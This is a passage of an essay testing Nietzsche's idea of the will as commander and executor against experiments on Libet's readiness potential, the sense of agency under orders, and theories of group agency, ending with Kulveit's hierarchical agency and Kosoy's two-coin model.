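Here *I* is a weak, steady push that comes from having to move at some point, and *k* is a leak that drains activity faster the more of it there is. Without noise, the activity would settle at *I*/*k*, just below the threshold for moving. Noise makes it wander around that level, and the person moves when it happens to cross the threshold. Averaging the activity leading up to many such crossings produces a gradual rise, even though no preparation for the movement began when the rise starts.

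Schurger and colleagues chose the model's settings to fit how long people waited before moving, and the same settings closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential (*r*² = 0.96). They also tested a new prediction by repeating Libet's task with clicks at random moments, which told participants to press a button at once. Nobody could prepare for a particular click, yet the fastest responses followed a slow shift in brain activity that began before the click and went in the same direction as the readiness potential. According to the model, this is because people respond quickly when their motor system happens to be close to the threshold at the time of the click.

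If Schurger and colleagues' model is right, the brain settles on moving when its activity crosses a threshold about 150 milliseconds before the movement, not half a second before. That is roughly when people say they felt the urge, so the feeling would be fairly accurate about the time of the decision. Schurger and colleagues leave open whether the urge has any effect. Either way, the commander can take little credit, because in their model the moment is a matter of chance. This resembles Nietzsche's view that a thought comes when "it" wishes.

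Noise may not fully explain the readiness potential. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) compared people who chose when to skip ahead in a task with people who skipped on instruction. The brain signal varied less from trial to trial as self-chosen skips approached, which suggests some consistent preparation. A model with steady ramps of varying steepness can also explain the potential's shape and people's waiting times.

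### Interrupting people before they act

Researchers can avoid the clock by interrupting people and asking what they were about to do. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, had students press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds. On roughly half the trials a tone signalled them to stop, and they then said whether they had already been preparing to press.

The readiness potential before the tone was no stronger when participants said yes than when they said no. It did appear on trials where the tone came too late to stop them from pressing the key. Adding those trials to the "yes" answers made the potential appear linked to awareness, which may explain why earlier experiments found such a link. Gavenas and colleagues also note several clock studies in which the start of the potential didn't vary with the reported time of the wish. This counts against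 the view that the process behind the potential causes both the wish and the movement, because an earlier start should then bring an earlier wish.

In *Action fluency and conscious intention*, Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026) found a different result with a more natural task. Fifty-one people typed as many words as they could from a category such as animals. Tones sometimes interrupted them between words, and they then said whether they had been about to type and, if so, which word. By this measure, conscious intentions arose more than a second before the estimated start of typing, and activity resembling the readiness potential was stronger when people reported an intention.

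A second is far longer than the fifth of a second in Libet's experiment, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Someone who has just thought of "giraffe" can truthfully say they were about to type it, though they may not yet have felt any urge to move a finger. Being asked could also make people notice an intention they would otherwise have missed.

Although the two experiments differ on the readiness potential, both link people's reports to preparation for a particular movement. Students who said they were preparing had already shown a change in rhythm over the motor cortex opposite the hand they used. In the typing task, people reported intentions after activity had shifted to the side opposite the hand that would type the first letter. So the feeling seems to carry some information about what the body is getting ready to do. Leiter could accept this, because a feeling that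 shares a cause with the preparation would carry such information even if it caused nothing itself.

### The shared cursor

Wegner published one of his most widely discussed experiments with Thalia Wheatley in 1999. A participant and a partner rested their hands on a board on top of a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor over pictures of objects on a screen, stopping from time to time. The partner secretly worked for the experimenters and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a chosen object. Over headphones, the participant heard words that sometimes named that object.

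Participants rated each stop from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop"). Shepherd reports that they gave forced stops an average of 44 when they had heard the object's name 30 seconds earlier, and 60 when they had heard it five seconds earlier. When the partner left the stopping to them, the average was 56.

The rise of 16 points supports Wegner's claim that people feel more responsible when a matching thought comes shortly before an event. But the ratings don't establish Wegner and Wheatley's conclusion that participants perceived the forced stops as intended. Mylopoulos objects that a rating just over halfway suggests uncertainty. The average of 56 for the participants' own stops supports her, because people who can't confidently claim their own stops can't easily disown someone else's.

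Wegner later stood a helper behind participants who faced a mirror, so that the helper's gloved hands looked like theirs. Participants who heard each instruction as the hands carried it out rated their control at 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 2.05 for those who heard nothing. This effect too is real, but even the higher rating is below the middle of the scale. Other researchers, using different tasks, have found that briefly showing people the effect of an action before they act also changes how responsible they feel. These results support the general idea but don't repeat the shared-cursor experiment.

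People can also do things without feeling that they do them. In facilitated communication, a helper holds the hand of someone who has difficulty speaking while that person types. *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* (2018) recounts how formerly silent people appeared to type whole sentences, until investigators discovered that the helpers were choosing the letters without realising it. *Voluntary and involuntary motor behaviours in the varieties of religious experience* (2025) describes a simpler case, in which people try to hold a weight on a string still but expect it to swing. They make it swing with tiny movements they don't experience as voluntary.

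These cases show that the feeling can be wrong in both directions. They don't show how often it is wrong in ordinary life, because the experimenters chose unusual situations that make authorship hard to judge. Shepherd compares the feeling to vision, which is generally accurate although tricks can mislead it. It would also be odd to infer from the shared cursor that intentions don't cause actions. When the partner forced a stop, the participant's intention had no chance to stop the cursor, so the forced stops are not evidence about what intentions do when people act alone.

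### Predicting what a movement will do

Wegner thought people infer that they caused an event when they try to explain it. In the comparator model, the feeling of authorship comes instead from how the brain controls movement. Suppose someone wants to turn on a light. Their motor system computes the signals to send to the arm, and a copy of those signals goes to a mechanism that predicts what the person will see and feel. If the light comes on as predicted, the person feels that they turned it on. If it stays dark, or comes on in the wrong colour, the mismatch weakens that feeling.

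A mechanism like this would make the feeling good evidence about which movements a person's own body produced, but weaker evidence about the commander. The signals it copies control the muscles, so in Nietzsche's terms they belong to the executor's work. The prediction would match the result equally well whether a habit or a conscious decision had started the arm moving.

Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, tested whether prediction matters at all. Participants tried to hit a target by moving a pen on a tablet, with the pen and cursor hidden. The target turned green for a hit and red for a miss, but the experimenters sometimes reversed the colours for hits and near misses. If the comparator model were right, participants who missed should feel less responsible for a green target than for a red one, because they would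 have predicted a miss from their movement.

Participants felt more responsible whenever the target turned green, whether or not they had hit it. In the first experiment, the data favoured the goal-matching explanation over the comparator explanation by a factor of more than 10¹¹⁶. Because people with their arms under a cloak might be unable to predict a near miss, the second experiment included larger errors. The result was the same. Schreiner and colleagues also cite research in which typists took responsibility for errors a computer had secretly inserted and credit for words it had secretly corrected.

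This is close to what Nietzsche meant by "L'effet c'est moi". People credited themselves with a success because it was the result they wanted, even when their own movement should have failed. But the experiment doesn't show that they enjoyed the success, or that enjoyment made them claim it, as Nietzsche's explanation requires.

The comparator may still work for the body. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (2026) reports that people who were good at judging how well they knew their own movements were not reliably good at judging how well they knew the effects of those movements. The paper finds some support for the comparator for bodily movements but casts doubt on extending it to events outside the body.

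Many researchers now combine the two theories. *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan* (2026) summarises the cue integration theory, in which people draw on both predictions about their movements and outside information, weighting each according to the situation. This explains the shared cursor well. With two hands on the board, people can tell little about who stopped the cursor from the sensations of moving it, so a word over the headphones can lead them to feel that they stopped it themselves. The same word would probably make little difference to someone using a mouse alone.

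*The Forward Model* distinguishes an immediate feeling of agency, which the comparator could produce, from a considered judgement, which also depends on what people believe about the situation. Wegner and Wheatley asked for the judgement. A person could misjudge who stopped a cursor even if their immediate feeling of moving their own hand was accurate.

### When a movement feels like someone else's

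Some people with schizophrenia have delusions of control, in which they believe that an outside force governs their thoughts or movements. Someone might intend to comb their hair and do so normally, yet insist that another person was moving their arm. They usually still recognise the arm as their own. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* (Braun, Debener and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the feeling that a limb belongs to you from the feeling that you control it, and a person can have the first without the second.

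Wegner's theory has trouble with such a case. The thought of combing came first, it matched the movement, and nobody else was touching the arm, so the theory predicts that the person would feel they did it. Wegner could reply that the person believes in another cause, but that belief is what needs explaining. According to the comparator model, even an intended movement will feel as if it came from outside if the brain fails to predict it properly. This can't be a complete explanation, because people whose elbow gets knocked also feel an unpredicted movement, and they don't usually conclude that someone has taken over their arm.

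In delusions of control, to use Nietzsche's terms, the commander has given an order and the executor has carried it out, but the person doesn't identify with the result. Nietzsche treats this identification as a habit that comes with successful willing. These delusions suggest that it also depends on something else, which can fail even when orders are given and obeyed as usual.

### Measuring the feeling without asking about it

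Ratings of responsibility depend on how people understand the question, so many researchers use an indirect measure called intentional binding. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a moment later, and then uses a clock to report when either the press or the tone happened. People tend to judge a voluntary press as later than it was and the resulting tone as earlier, so the two seem closer together.

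To calculate the effect, researchers also need baselines for when people judge a press without a tone, and a tone without a press, to have happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a participant judges a lone press to be 10 milliseconds earlier than it was and a lone tone 20 milliseconds earlier. When the press causes the tone, they judge the press to be 5 milliseconds later than it was and the tone 60 milliseconds earlier. Compared with the baselines, the judged time of the press has shifted 15 milliseconds later and that of the tone 40 milliseconds earlier, which adds up to 55 milliseconds of binding. Without the baselines, the figure would be 65. *Mirror-gazing-induced dissociation impairs self-reported and implicit sense of agency* (2026) uses this kind of correction, and *The sense of agency in near and far space* (2026) criticises studies that leave it out.

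Researchers disagree about what the corrected number measures. *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* (2025) cites many experiments in which binding appeared after voluntary actions but not after movements that someone else produced or that people only watched. This suggests intention matters. Critics think people perceive any two events as closer together in time when they believe one caused the other. A key press that causes a tone is both intended and a cause, so results from the standard task fit both explanations. A better test would keep the causal link and remove the intention, for example by having a machine press the key.

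Recent results make it hard to treat intentional binding as a simple measure of the sense of agency. People generally report a stronger sense of agency as they perform better, but in *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (2025) binding weakened as participants learned. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) tested the standard interpretation with preregistered hypotheses and found that binding was associated with the sense of agency when people acted with another person, but not with a computer. *The sense of agency in near and far space* goes further and calls it a misinterpretation to say that binding measures an implicit sense of agency.

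That verdict may be too strong, because binding often depends on voluntary action. But a change in binding alone can't show that someone feels more or less responsible, including in studies of people who give or follow orders. Binding is even weaker evidence about whether a conscious command caused the act, because both sides of the dispute expect it to occur when the person believes the command worked, even if the command did nothing.

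### Changing what people can think about

Experimenters can test for effects of conscious thought more directly by interfering with it and watching what people do. Russell draws on a 2011 review by Roy Baumeister, E. J. Masicampo and Kathleen Vohs of hundreds of experiments that manipulated conscious events, for instance by telling participants to think about something. In one experiment, people chose between snacks such as chocolate and fruit while remembering either a single digit or an eight-digit number. They followed their conscious attitudes to the food when remembering one digit, but their unconscious attitudes when remembering eight. In another, a demanding mental task made people more likely to choose chocolate cake over carrots.

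These experiments come closer than Libet's to testing whether the conscious self commands, because changing what people could consciously consider changed their choices. They also concern acts that people have reasons for, whereas Libet's students had no reason to bend their wrists at one moment rather than another. The results fit Katsafanas's picture, in which a decision strengthens one side of an inner conflict and sometimes changes the outcome.

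These results don't prove that consciousness itself affected the choice. Remembering eight digits uses up memory that unconscious processes might need too, so the load could have disrupted those processes directly. Leiter could also say that the thought about healthy food affected the choice, but not because it was conscious. He would then have to accept that the event people experience as a decision can help cause what they do, unlike the light on a kettle, which doesn't help heat the water.

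## Do people who give orders feel the result as their own?

Nietzsche assumes that a governing class experiences the successes of its state as its own. A minister opening a bridge may say "we built it" out of habit or to win votes, so his speech is poor evidence for this. Psychologists have looked for better evidence by setting up small chains of command in the laboratory, where one person decides what will happen and another does it.

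Most of these experiments measure the sense of agency in two ways. Participants rate how responsible they felt, usually as a percentage. They also estimate the delay between a key press and a tone in milliseconds, and researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. This second method measures intentional binding without a clock, and the doubts about what binding measures apply to it too.

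### What obeying does to the person who obeys

*Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) studied people who carry out orders. Volunteers took turns as "agent" and "victim". On each trial the agent could earn a little money by taking it from the victim or, in a smaller group, by giving the victim a painful electric shock. Sometimes agents chose freely, and sometimes an experimenter stood beside them and gave orders. On average, agents judged the interval between their key press and the tone it produced to be 370 milliseconds when they chose and 437 milliseconds when they obeyed.

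The estimates under orders were no different from those for passive movements, which the participants did not initiate. In a second experiment, participants rated their responsibility at 87% for free choices, 35% for ordered ones and 18% for passive movements. Like soldiers, they understood their orders and could have refused. Their ratings distinguished obeying from being moved, but by the indirect measure they experienced obeying much as if something else had moved them.

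*Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time* points out that these participants swapped roles and made their free choices first, unlike the people in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. That later study also found longer time estimates under orders. But Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021), in *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, did not find the effect on average in people who did the task inside a brain scanner.

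The reduction in people's sense of agency under orders also varies with their place in a hierarchy. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) found this reduction in civilian students and senior officer cadets, but not in junior cadets or privates. Even when they chose freely, junior cadets gave longer estimates than civilians of the time between their action and its result, which is taken as a sign of weaker agency, so orders had less agency to reduce. If long practice in obeying causes this, executors who only obey may come to feel little agency even when nobody is commanding them. However, the study compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through years of service.

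### Commander, agent and victim

If people lose some of their sense of agency when they obey orders, the person giving the orders might gain it. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, call this the "socially optimistic" hypothesis, because someone would at least feel that they had caused any resulting harm. On the "socially pessimistic" hypothesis, neither the person giving the orders nor the person obeying them would feel that they had caused it.

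In the first experiment, 36 women came to the laboratory in groups of three, and each played commander, agent and victim in turn. The agent had two keys. One gave the victim a painful shock on the hand and earned the agent five cents, and the other did neither. A tone followed either key after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds. In one condition the agent chose freely while the commander watched. In the other, the commander stood beside the agent and told her on every trial whether to give a shock, and both of them earned the money. The commander and the agent separately estimated the time between the *agent's* key press and the tone. The results for the 35 women in the analysis were:

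| Role | Judged interval | Rated responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Agent choosing freely | 437 ms | 89% |
| Agent under orders | 487 ms | 41% |
| Commander giving orders | 477 ms | 81.5% |
| Commander only watching | 475 ms | not reported |

Taking orders lengthened the agents' estimates by 50 milliseconds, but giving orders changed the commanders' estimates by only 2. The Bayes factor for the commanders was 0.23, so the data were about four times as likely if commanding had no effect as if it had the kind of effect that free choice had on agents in 2016. Commanders also gave longer estimates than free agents, although both had decided what would happen. Yet commanders claimed 81.5% responsibility and free agents 89%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

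The comparison between commanders and free agents is flawed because only the agents pressed a key. Commanders spoke and then judged an interval that began when someone else pressed it. Binding experiments usually concern a person's own movements, so the commanders' long estimates might reflect the missing movement rather than their being in command.

In the second experiment, with 31 women in the analysis, the commander gave orders by keyboard, so every trial began with her moving her hand. When she pressed "shock" or "no shock", an instruction appeared on the agent's screen, the agent pressed a key, and the tone followed. The commander now judged the time from her own key press to the tone, and headphones kept her from hearing the agent's key. The conditions differed in how much her choice determined the outcome. They also differed in pay, because she earned nothing from shocks when the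 agent was free to ignore her.

Commanders rated their responsibility at 90% when the agent had to obey them, 64% when the computer showed the agent an instruction that matched the commander's choice only half the time, and 42% when the agent was free to ignore the instruction. The commanders' time estimates, corrected for the actual delays, did not differ reliably between the three conditions, but the agents' did. Agents' estimates were 372 milliseconds when they could choose, and 413 and 411 when they had to obey.

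Caspar and colleagues conclude that people who choose an outcome but leave the action to someone else do not feel a full sense of agency. The second experiment supports this less strongly than it seems to. The commanders' intervals included the agent's reaction time, which made them longer and more variable and could have hidden a small difference, although other studies have found binding over delays of up to four seconds. Commanders and agents also judged different intervals, so their estimates are not comparable. The commanders' equal estimates in all three conditions might mean that they felt little agency throughout, or that they felt a lot, since their key press always led to a tone. The best evidence that commanding gives less sense of agency than acting is still the 40-millisecond difference in the first experiment, where commanders had no key to press.

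Giving orders did not consistently make people harsher. Participants chose slightly more shocks as commanders than as free agents in the first experiment (31.6 against 29.2 out of 60), but fewer in the second (31.3 against 36.3). Caspar and colleagues suspect that agents in the second experiment hid behind the commander, because the victim couldn't tell which of the two had decided on the shock.

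Disobeying an instruction did not reliably shorten agents' estimates, though they might have been expected to feel the act as especially their own. *A neuroscience approach to investigating how hierarchy influences moral behaviour* even reports a reduced sense of agency in military participants who disobeyed.

### Passing orders on

Many people who give orders are only relaying them. In one version of Milgram's experiment, obedience rose from 65% to 92.5% when participants watched another person deliver the punishment rather than delivering it themselves. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) compared people who chose their own orders (commanders) with people who passed on an experimenter's (intermediaries). A human carried out the intermediaries' orders, while commanders sometimes had a human executor and sometimes a simple robot that pressed the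 button they had chosen.

In the first study, which used a brain scanner, participants rated their responsibility at 81% when they commanded a human, 82% when they commanded the robot and 56% when they relayed orders. Regions associated with empathy responded more when the victim received a shock. This response did not differ detectably between the roles, but the analysis included 23 people and could have detected only a large difference. Some regions linked to social perception were more active in people from an earlier study who had pressed the button themselves.

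The second study recorded brain activity from the scalp and included time estimates. Responsibility ratings were 76% for commanding a human, 86% for commanding the robot and 56% for relaying orders. Time estimates from 28 people showed no difference between these roles, and the data favoured no difference over a difference by a factor of about 28. But the study had no condition in which participants acted for themselves, so Caspar and colleagues say they can't tell whether commanders and intermediaries both felt little agency or both felt a lot.

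Nietzsche calls the under-wills "useful instruments", and the ten extra points for the robot may mean that people claim more of a deed when the executor is a mere instrument and can't share the blame. One brain response to the victim's shock was also larger when the robot carried out the order. But the scanner study found no clear difference in ratings between human and robot, so the evidence for this explanation is only suggestive.

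A later brain-scanning study, *Neural correlates of the sense of agency in free and coerced moral decision-making* (Caspar, Rovai and colleagues, 2025), tested officer cadets and civilians as both agents and commanders. Binding, the indirect measure of agency, was weaker under orders than under free choice in both roles. Commanders who chose what to order therefore seemed to feel more agency than commanders who were following orders themselves, a difference the 2022 study had not found. Cadets and civilians did not differ after correction for multiple comparisons.

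The study included 19 cadets and 24 civilians, according to Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain*. In that article, study co-author Axel Cleeremans cautioned that the cadets were training as officers, who learn to take responsibility, and that low-ranking soldiers might respond differently. The samples are too small for either the 2022 or the 2025 result to settle whether choosing an order adds to a commander's sense of agency. Even if it does, commanders could still feel less agency than people who act for themselves.

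### Feeling control over someone else's movements

Other experiments without shocks test whether one person's sense of agency can extend to another person's movements. In *Action and perception in social contexts*, Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014) had 28 people work in pairs. The leader pressed a key whenever they liked, which produced a tone, and the tone was the follower's signal to press a second key as quickly as possible. Leaders judged the time between their key press and the tone to be shorter than followers did, as one would expect if leaders felt they had caused the tone. They also judged the time between the tone and the follower's key press to be shorter than followers did, as if the follower's response were another effect of their own act.

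Pfister and colleagues' experiment seems to show that a leader feels agency for a follower's movement. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way* summarises a second experiment, in which the follower's key press produced its own tone and neither person showed binding for the interval between the press and that tone. The leader's sense of agency therefore extended to the follower's key press but not to its result. Nietzsche's governing class, by contrast, identifies with results, such as the finished bridge.

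The shorter estimates may not show that leaders felt agency for the follower's response. In the raw figures, followers also strongly underestimated the time before the leader's tone, though they were only waiting for it. They did not underestimate their own reaction times in this way. Perhaps everyone underestimates such intervals except a person who is busy reacting. If a third person who only watched gave the same estimates as the leader, being in charge would not explain the result.

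In the mirror experiment by Wegner, Betsy Sparrow and Lea Winerman, participants reported feeling somewhat more in control of a helper's hands when they heard each instruction as the hands followed it. *Social Agency as a continuum* calls this "vicarious agency", meaning that people wrongly attribute another person's act to themselves, and interprets Pfister and colleagues' leaders the same way.

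But Wegner's participants gave no commands. They heard instructions that someone else had chosen and saw hands where their own would normally be. If a matching thought and a body in the right place can produce some feeling of control, people may be able to identify with whoever carries out an action without first feeling the affect of command.

Pfister and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sukhvinder Obhi and Preston Hall in which two people each rested a finger on the same space bar. When one started to press, the other joined in, and a tone followed. Both showed binding for the tone, but only the person who had started the press claimed responsibility. Commanders in the 2018 experiments claimed responsibility without showing any added binding, so either effect can occur without the other.

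### Claiming a deed and experiencing it

The ratings come closer than binding to measuring what Nietzsche means by identification. A governing class can identify with a successful harvest and count it as its own achievement without feeling as if it had cut the corn. Binding, if it measures agency at all, reflects how the act and its effect seem at the time. Weak binding in commanders therefore doesn't count against Nietzsche's claim about rulers, and the high ratings partly support it.

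The ratings fit less well with Nietzsche's claim that commanders take too much credit. The responsibility commanders claimed fell from 90% to 64% to 42% as their influence over the outcome decreased. A vain commander would presumably have claimed the same share each time. Participants also accepted some responsibility when they carried out orders, rating their own at 41%. These percentages don't have to add up to 100, so a commander can claim a large share without denying the executor's.

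These experiments offer even less evidence of pleasure. Nietzsche thinks people identify with the executor because they enjoy the success. The commanders in the 2018 study claimed responsibility for hurting someone, and most participants said they felt bad about it. Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders may have reported feeling responsible because they knew they should. That would make them more like the citizens in Plato's *Republic*, who say "mine" about losses as well as gains, than like Nietzsche's happy rulers.

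The shock experiments tested blame, but Nietzsche's comparison concerns credit. A closer test would have commanders order an agent to do something worthwhile, such as winning money for a third person, and then ask them to divide the credit between themselves and the agent. If Nietzsche is right, commanders should claim more than their share when the plan succeeds, and the more they enjoy the success, the more they should claim.

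### From two people to one

Even a sound finding about one person commanding another might not apply to someone getting out of bed. The person who decides to get up also feels the cold floor and the weight of their legs, whereas a commander in the laboratory doesn't feel the agent's finger move. Caspar and colleagues describe their experiment as splitting action between two brains, with one choosing the act and the other controlling the movement. They suggest that commanders estimated long time intervals because they lacked the bodily signals that normally accompany action.

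If that explanation is correct, commanders have a weak sense of agency because someone else's body carries out the order, and the weakness should disappear when commander and executor belong to the same person. This would help Nietzsche's account of the individual but weaken his comparison with the state. Within a person, the executor's sensations reach whoever gave the order, so it is easy to overlook that there were two parties, whereas a minister has to learn from a report that a bridge is finished.

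Two people can share some of these sensations. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, partners moved a single cursor with motorised arms that pulled each person's hand towards the cursor's position, so each could feel when the other was moving differently. Nobody gave orders, but in some pairs one person came to lead and the other to follow. Differences between people in binding and reported agency matched who led and who followed. The paper attributes this to how well each person could predict the movement. Such prediction would be much harder for a commander who can't feel the executor's hand.

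An experiment could address this gap by separating the order from the movement within one body. Participants would choose whether to try for a small prize and signal their choice with a foot pedal, except on half the trials, when an experimenter would choose for them. A key would then be pressed by the participant, by the participant's finger moved through electrical stimulation of the muscles, or by another person. A tone would follow. Participants would estimate the time from the key press to the tone, rate their enjoyment and divide the credit for any prize.

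*Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (2025) describes a paralysed person who regained the use of a hand through a device that read signals from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The experimenters altered how the hand's movement related to what the person intended. The timing of brain rhythms just before the movement predicted whether the person judged the action to be their own.

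In the proposed experiment, participants whose finger is stimulated to press the key would feel the press without the usual signals from the brain to the muscles. If that feeling is enough to make an ordered movement seem like one's own, participants should give equally short estimates whether they press the key themselves or the stimulation moves their finger. If the brain's signals are necessary, estimates for the stimulated finger should be as long as those for another person's finger. Nietzsche's explanation of identification would gain support if people also took more credit for the prizes they enjoyed more, even when someone else's finger had won them.

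## When do many agents make up one agent?

A commander and an agent in a laboratory remain two people, however well they work together. Nietzsche describes a single person, such as someone getting out of bed, as a society of drives. If he is right, something has to make the society a single agent. That could be a commander or just a way of reaching decisions.

*Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, sets out conditions for a group to count as an agent. Their simplest example of an agent is a small robot that stands fallen cylinders upright. It has states that represent how things are, states that specify how they should be, and the ability to act when the two don't match. A group can meet the same conditions if its members together form beliefs and aims for the group and act on them. The group's beliefs must also respond to evidence and be consistent with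 each other, at least most of the time. If a company's board resolved both that the company could afford a new factory and that it couldn't, the company would have no basis for deciding whether to build one.

Reviewing List and Pettit's book, Champagne (2012) jokes that they make treating groups as agents look very difficult, though teenagers do it all the time. The hard part is deriving the group's views from those of its members.

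### Three judges

Suppose a court must decide whether a builder owes damages. He owes them only if his contract set a deadline (*p*) and he missed it (*q*). Three judges vote on each question.

| | *p*: there was a deadline | *q*: he missed it | *p* and *q*: he owes damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

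The majority view is inconsistent even though each judge's view is consistent. The court has only four consistent ways to answer all three questions. If it accepts both *p* and *q*, it must award damages, which two of the three judges oppose. If it rejects *p*, *q* or both, it overrules the majority on each one it rejects. So unless the court leaves a question unanswered, it has to adopt a view that most of its members reject.

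List and Pettit proved in 2002 that better voting rules can't remove the problem. No procedure can accept every combination of consistent views that members might hold, always return complete and consistent answers, count all members equally, and settle every question by the same rule from the members' views on that question alone. A group that wants consistent answers has to give up one of the other requirements. It could stop counting members equally and let judge A decide everything, since A's views are consistent. List and Pettit prefer to stop settling each question separately. For example, the court could vote on *p* and *q* and derive the verdict from the results.

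This procedure can lead a group to a decision that every member rejects. For example, a town might repair a road only if its voters agree that five conditions hold. If a different fifth of the voters doubts each condition, every condition wins 80% of the vote and the repairs go ahead, even though every voter thinks they shouldn't. The town's decision still depends entirely on what the voters think, but nobody could work it out by asking them only whether to repair the road.

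Nietzsche blamed vanity for the gap between what the "I" claims and what the parts do. The example of the court suggests a more innocent reason for a similar gap. Someone might agree on Monday that running before work would do them good, and on Tuesday that they have time for it, with most of their parts in favour both times. To be consistent, they must conclude on Wednesday that they should get up and run, even if most of their parts are against it. An "I" that has to stand by its earlier answers can't simply report what most of its parts want now.

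This assumes that the parts have opinions on such questions, which is implausible for a drive for warmth. Parts that do have opinions might also misreport them. Judge B thinks the builder owes nothing, but the court will award damages if everyone votes honestly. Although B believes there was a deadline, he can vote "no" on that question to make *p* fail and get the verdict he thinks is right.

### Agents at two levels

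List and Pettit ask what makes a group an agent. Jan Kulveit, who leads an AI safety research group at Charles University in Prague, wants a theory that describes the group and its members together. He calls for one in *Hierarchical Agency*, a November 2024 post written as an edited conversation with the AI model Claude. The post is about systems in which it is useful to treat at least two layers as agents, such as a company and its departments.

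Kulveit counts a group as an agent if treating it as having beliefs and goals helps predict what it will do. He borrows this way of predicting from Dennett, who calls it the intentional stance. Supposing that a company wants to enter a market, and believes its rival is short of money, may predict a good deal about what the company will do. Supposing that an alarm clock wants its owner to get up adds nothing, because one can already predict when it will ring from the physics of its parts or, more easily, from its design. Claude suggested that a crowd in a shopping mall would fail this test, and Kulveit agreed with the general idea. He admits that he has no satisfactory account of what makes a collective a real agent, and he uses the test in the meantime.

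A person easily passes the test, but it is less clear that a person's parts do. We can predict something by saying that hunger aims at food. But saying that the hunger believes there is bread in the kitchen doesn't let us predict anything more than saying that the hungry person believes it. If this is true of drives in general, then a person is one agent whose many parts are not agents, and Kulveit's theory would apply better to companies than to minds.

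Kulveit wants the theory to describe the parts and the whole with the same kind of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote to produce a contract would not qualify, because a contract isn't an agent. The objects must represent something like beliefs and goals, and the parts and the whole must be able to have goals about each other. For example, a company may want its employees to be more loyal, and the employees may want the company to be less greedy. The theory should also be able to describe a whole that gains agency at the expense of its parts.

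In the AXRP interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit explains why existing theories of how agents combine are inadequate. Social choice theory, which studies how individual preferences combine into collective decisions, describes how members affect the group but not how the group affects its members. Market models cover both effects, since traders set prices and prices change what traders do. But traders in these models only place orders, while real people also advise each other and make private deals. Kulveit also worries that a pure market would drive out parts with less computing power.

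Nietzsche's 1885 notes would meet the first of Kulveit's requirements, because they describe the rulers and the ruled as the same kind of being. The notes contain no mathematics, but Kulveit's proposal doesn't yet either. Kulveit compares current knowledge of the subject to what people knew about conflict and cooperation before game theory.

### Suppressing parts or cooperating with them

Kulveit wants the theory to include goals about other levels, partly because people differ so much in how they treat their own parts. Some people, he says, have an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motivations. He tries to arrange things so that his own desires benefit from working together and "trust the whole". He hopes a good theory could define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

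The two arrangements could look the same on a given morning. Two people get up at six to study. One has learned to ignore tiredness altogether, and the other has promised themselves a free evening and keeps the promise. A theory based only on which drive won would describe both people the same way. To tell them apart, it has to include how each person treats the drive that lost, including whether that drive gets anything in return.

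Suppressing a part is sometimes fair. In the AXRP interview, Kulveit gives the example of adults who drop childhood preferences that now seem foolish to them, which removes those preferences from the "ruling coalition". He wants a theory that distinguishes fair changes of this kind from unfair ones. He also expects that a whole often treats its parts well only because it needs them. He argues that states that live off oil or diamonds depend less on their people and so tend to be less democratic. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that Norway and Australia are both rich in resources and democratic. Kulveit replies that these countries may have had good institutions first. Nietzsche's regents also depend on those they rule, so by Kulveit's argument they would have a reason to be considerate.

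### Two coins

A review comment on Kulveit's post offers a small mathematical model of when a group has intentions of its own. The comment is almost certainly by Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment. According to the comment, extending the model into a full theory would require infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy helped develop. In *voting results for the 2024 review*, the organisers of the forum's annual review also single her out among the 94 people who reviewed posts from that year.

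In Kosoy's model, an agent picks one of several choices, and the outcome depends on the choice and on the state of the world. We may ascribe intent to a choice *d* if there is some belief and some utility function *u* for which *d* alone gives the highest expected value of *u*. The belief may be one on which the world would be different if the agent chose differently. Ties don't count, because every choice would be best for an agent that valued all outcomes equally, so we could ascribe intent to any choice.

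Two players can each lay down heads, lay down tails, or flip a fair coin. Suppose both flip. The first player's flip counts as intentional if she wants the coins to match and has these beliefs:

| Her choice | What she thinks the other player would do | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Tails | 0 |
| Tails | Heads | 0 |
| Flip | Flip | ½ |

Flipping is better for her than any other choice. The second player's flip is intentional too, if he wants the coins to differ and thinks she would match whichever side he chose. Each player acts as if the other could predict any settled plan.

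Treated as a single agent, the pair has nine joint choices and no outside opponent. If both players flip, each of the four results (heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–heads and tails–tails) has a chance of ¼. If the pair values these results at 8, 4, 2 and 2, flipping is worth 4 on average, but laying down two heads is worth 8. No other values would make flipping the single best choice, because an average can never exceed the largest number in it. If all four values are equal, flipping only ties with the other choices. The pair therefore has no intent, even though both players do.

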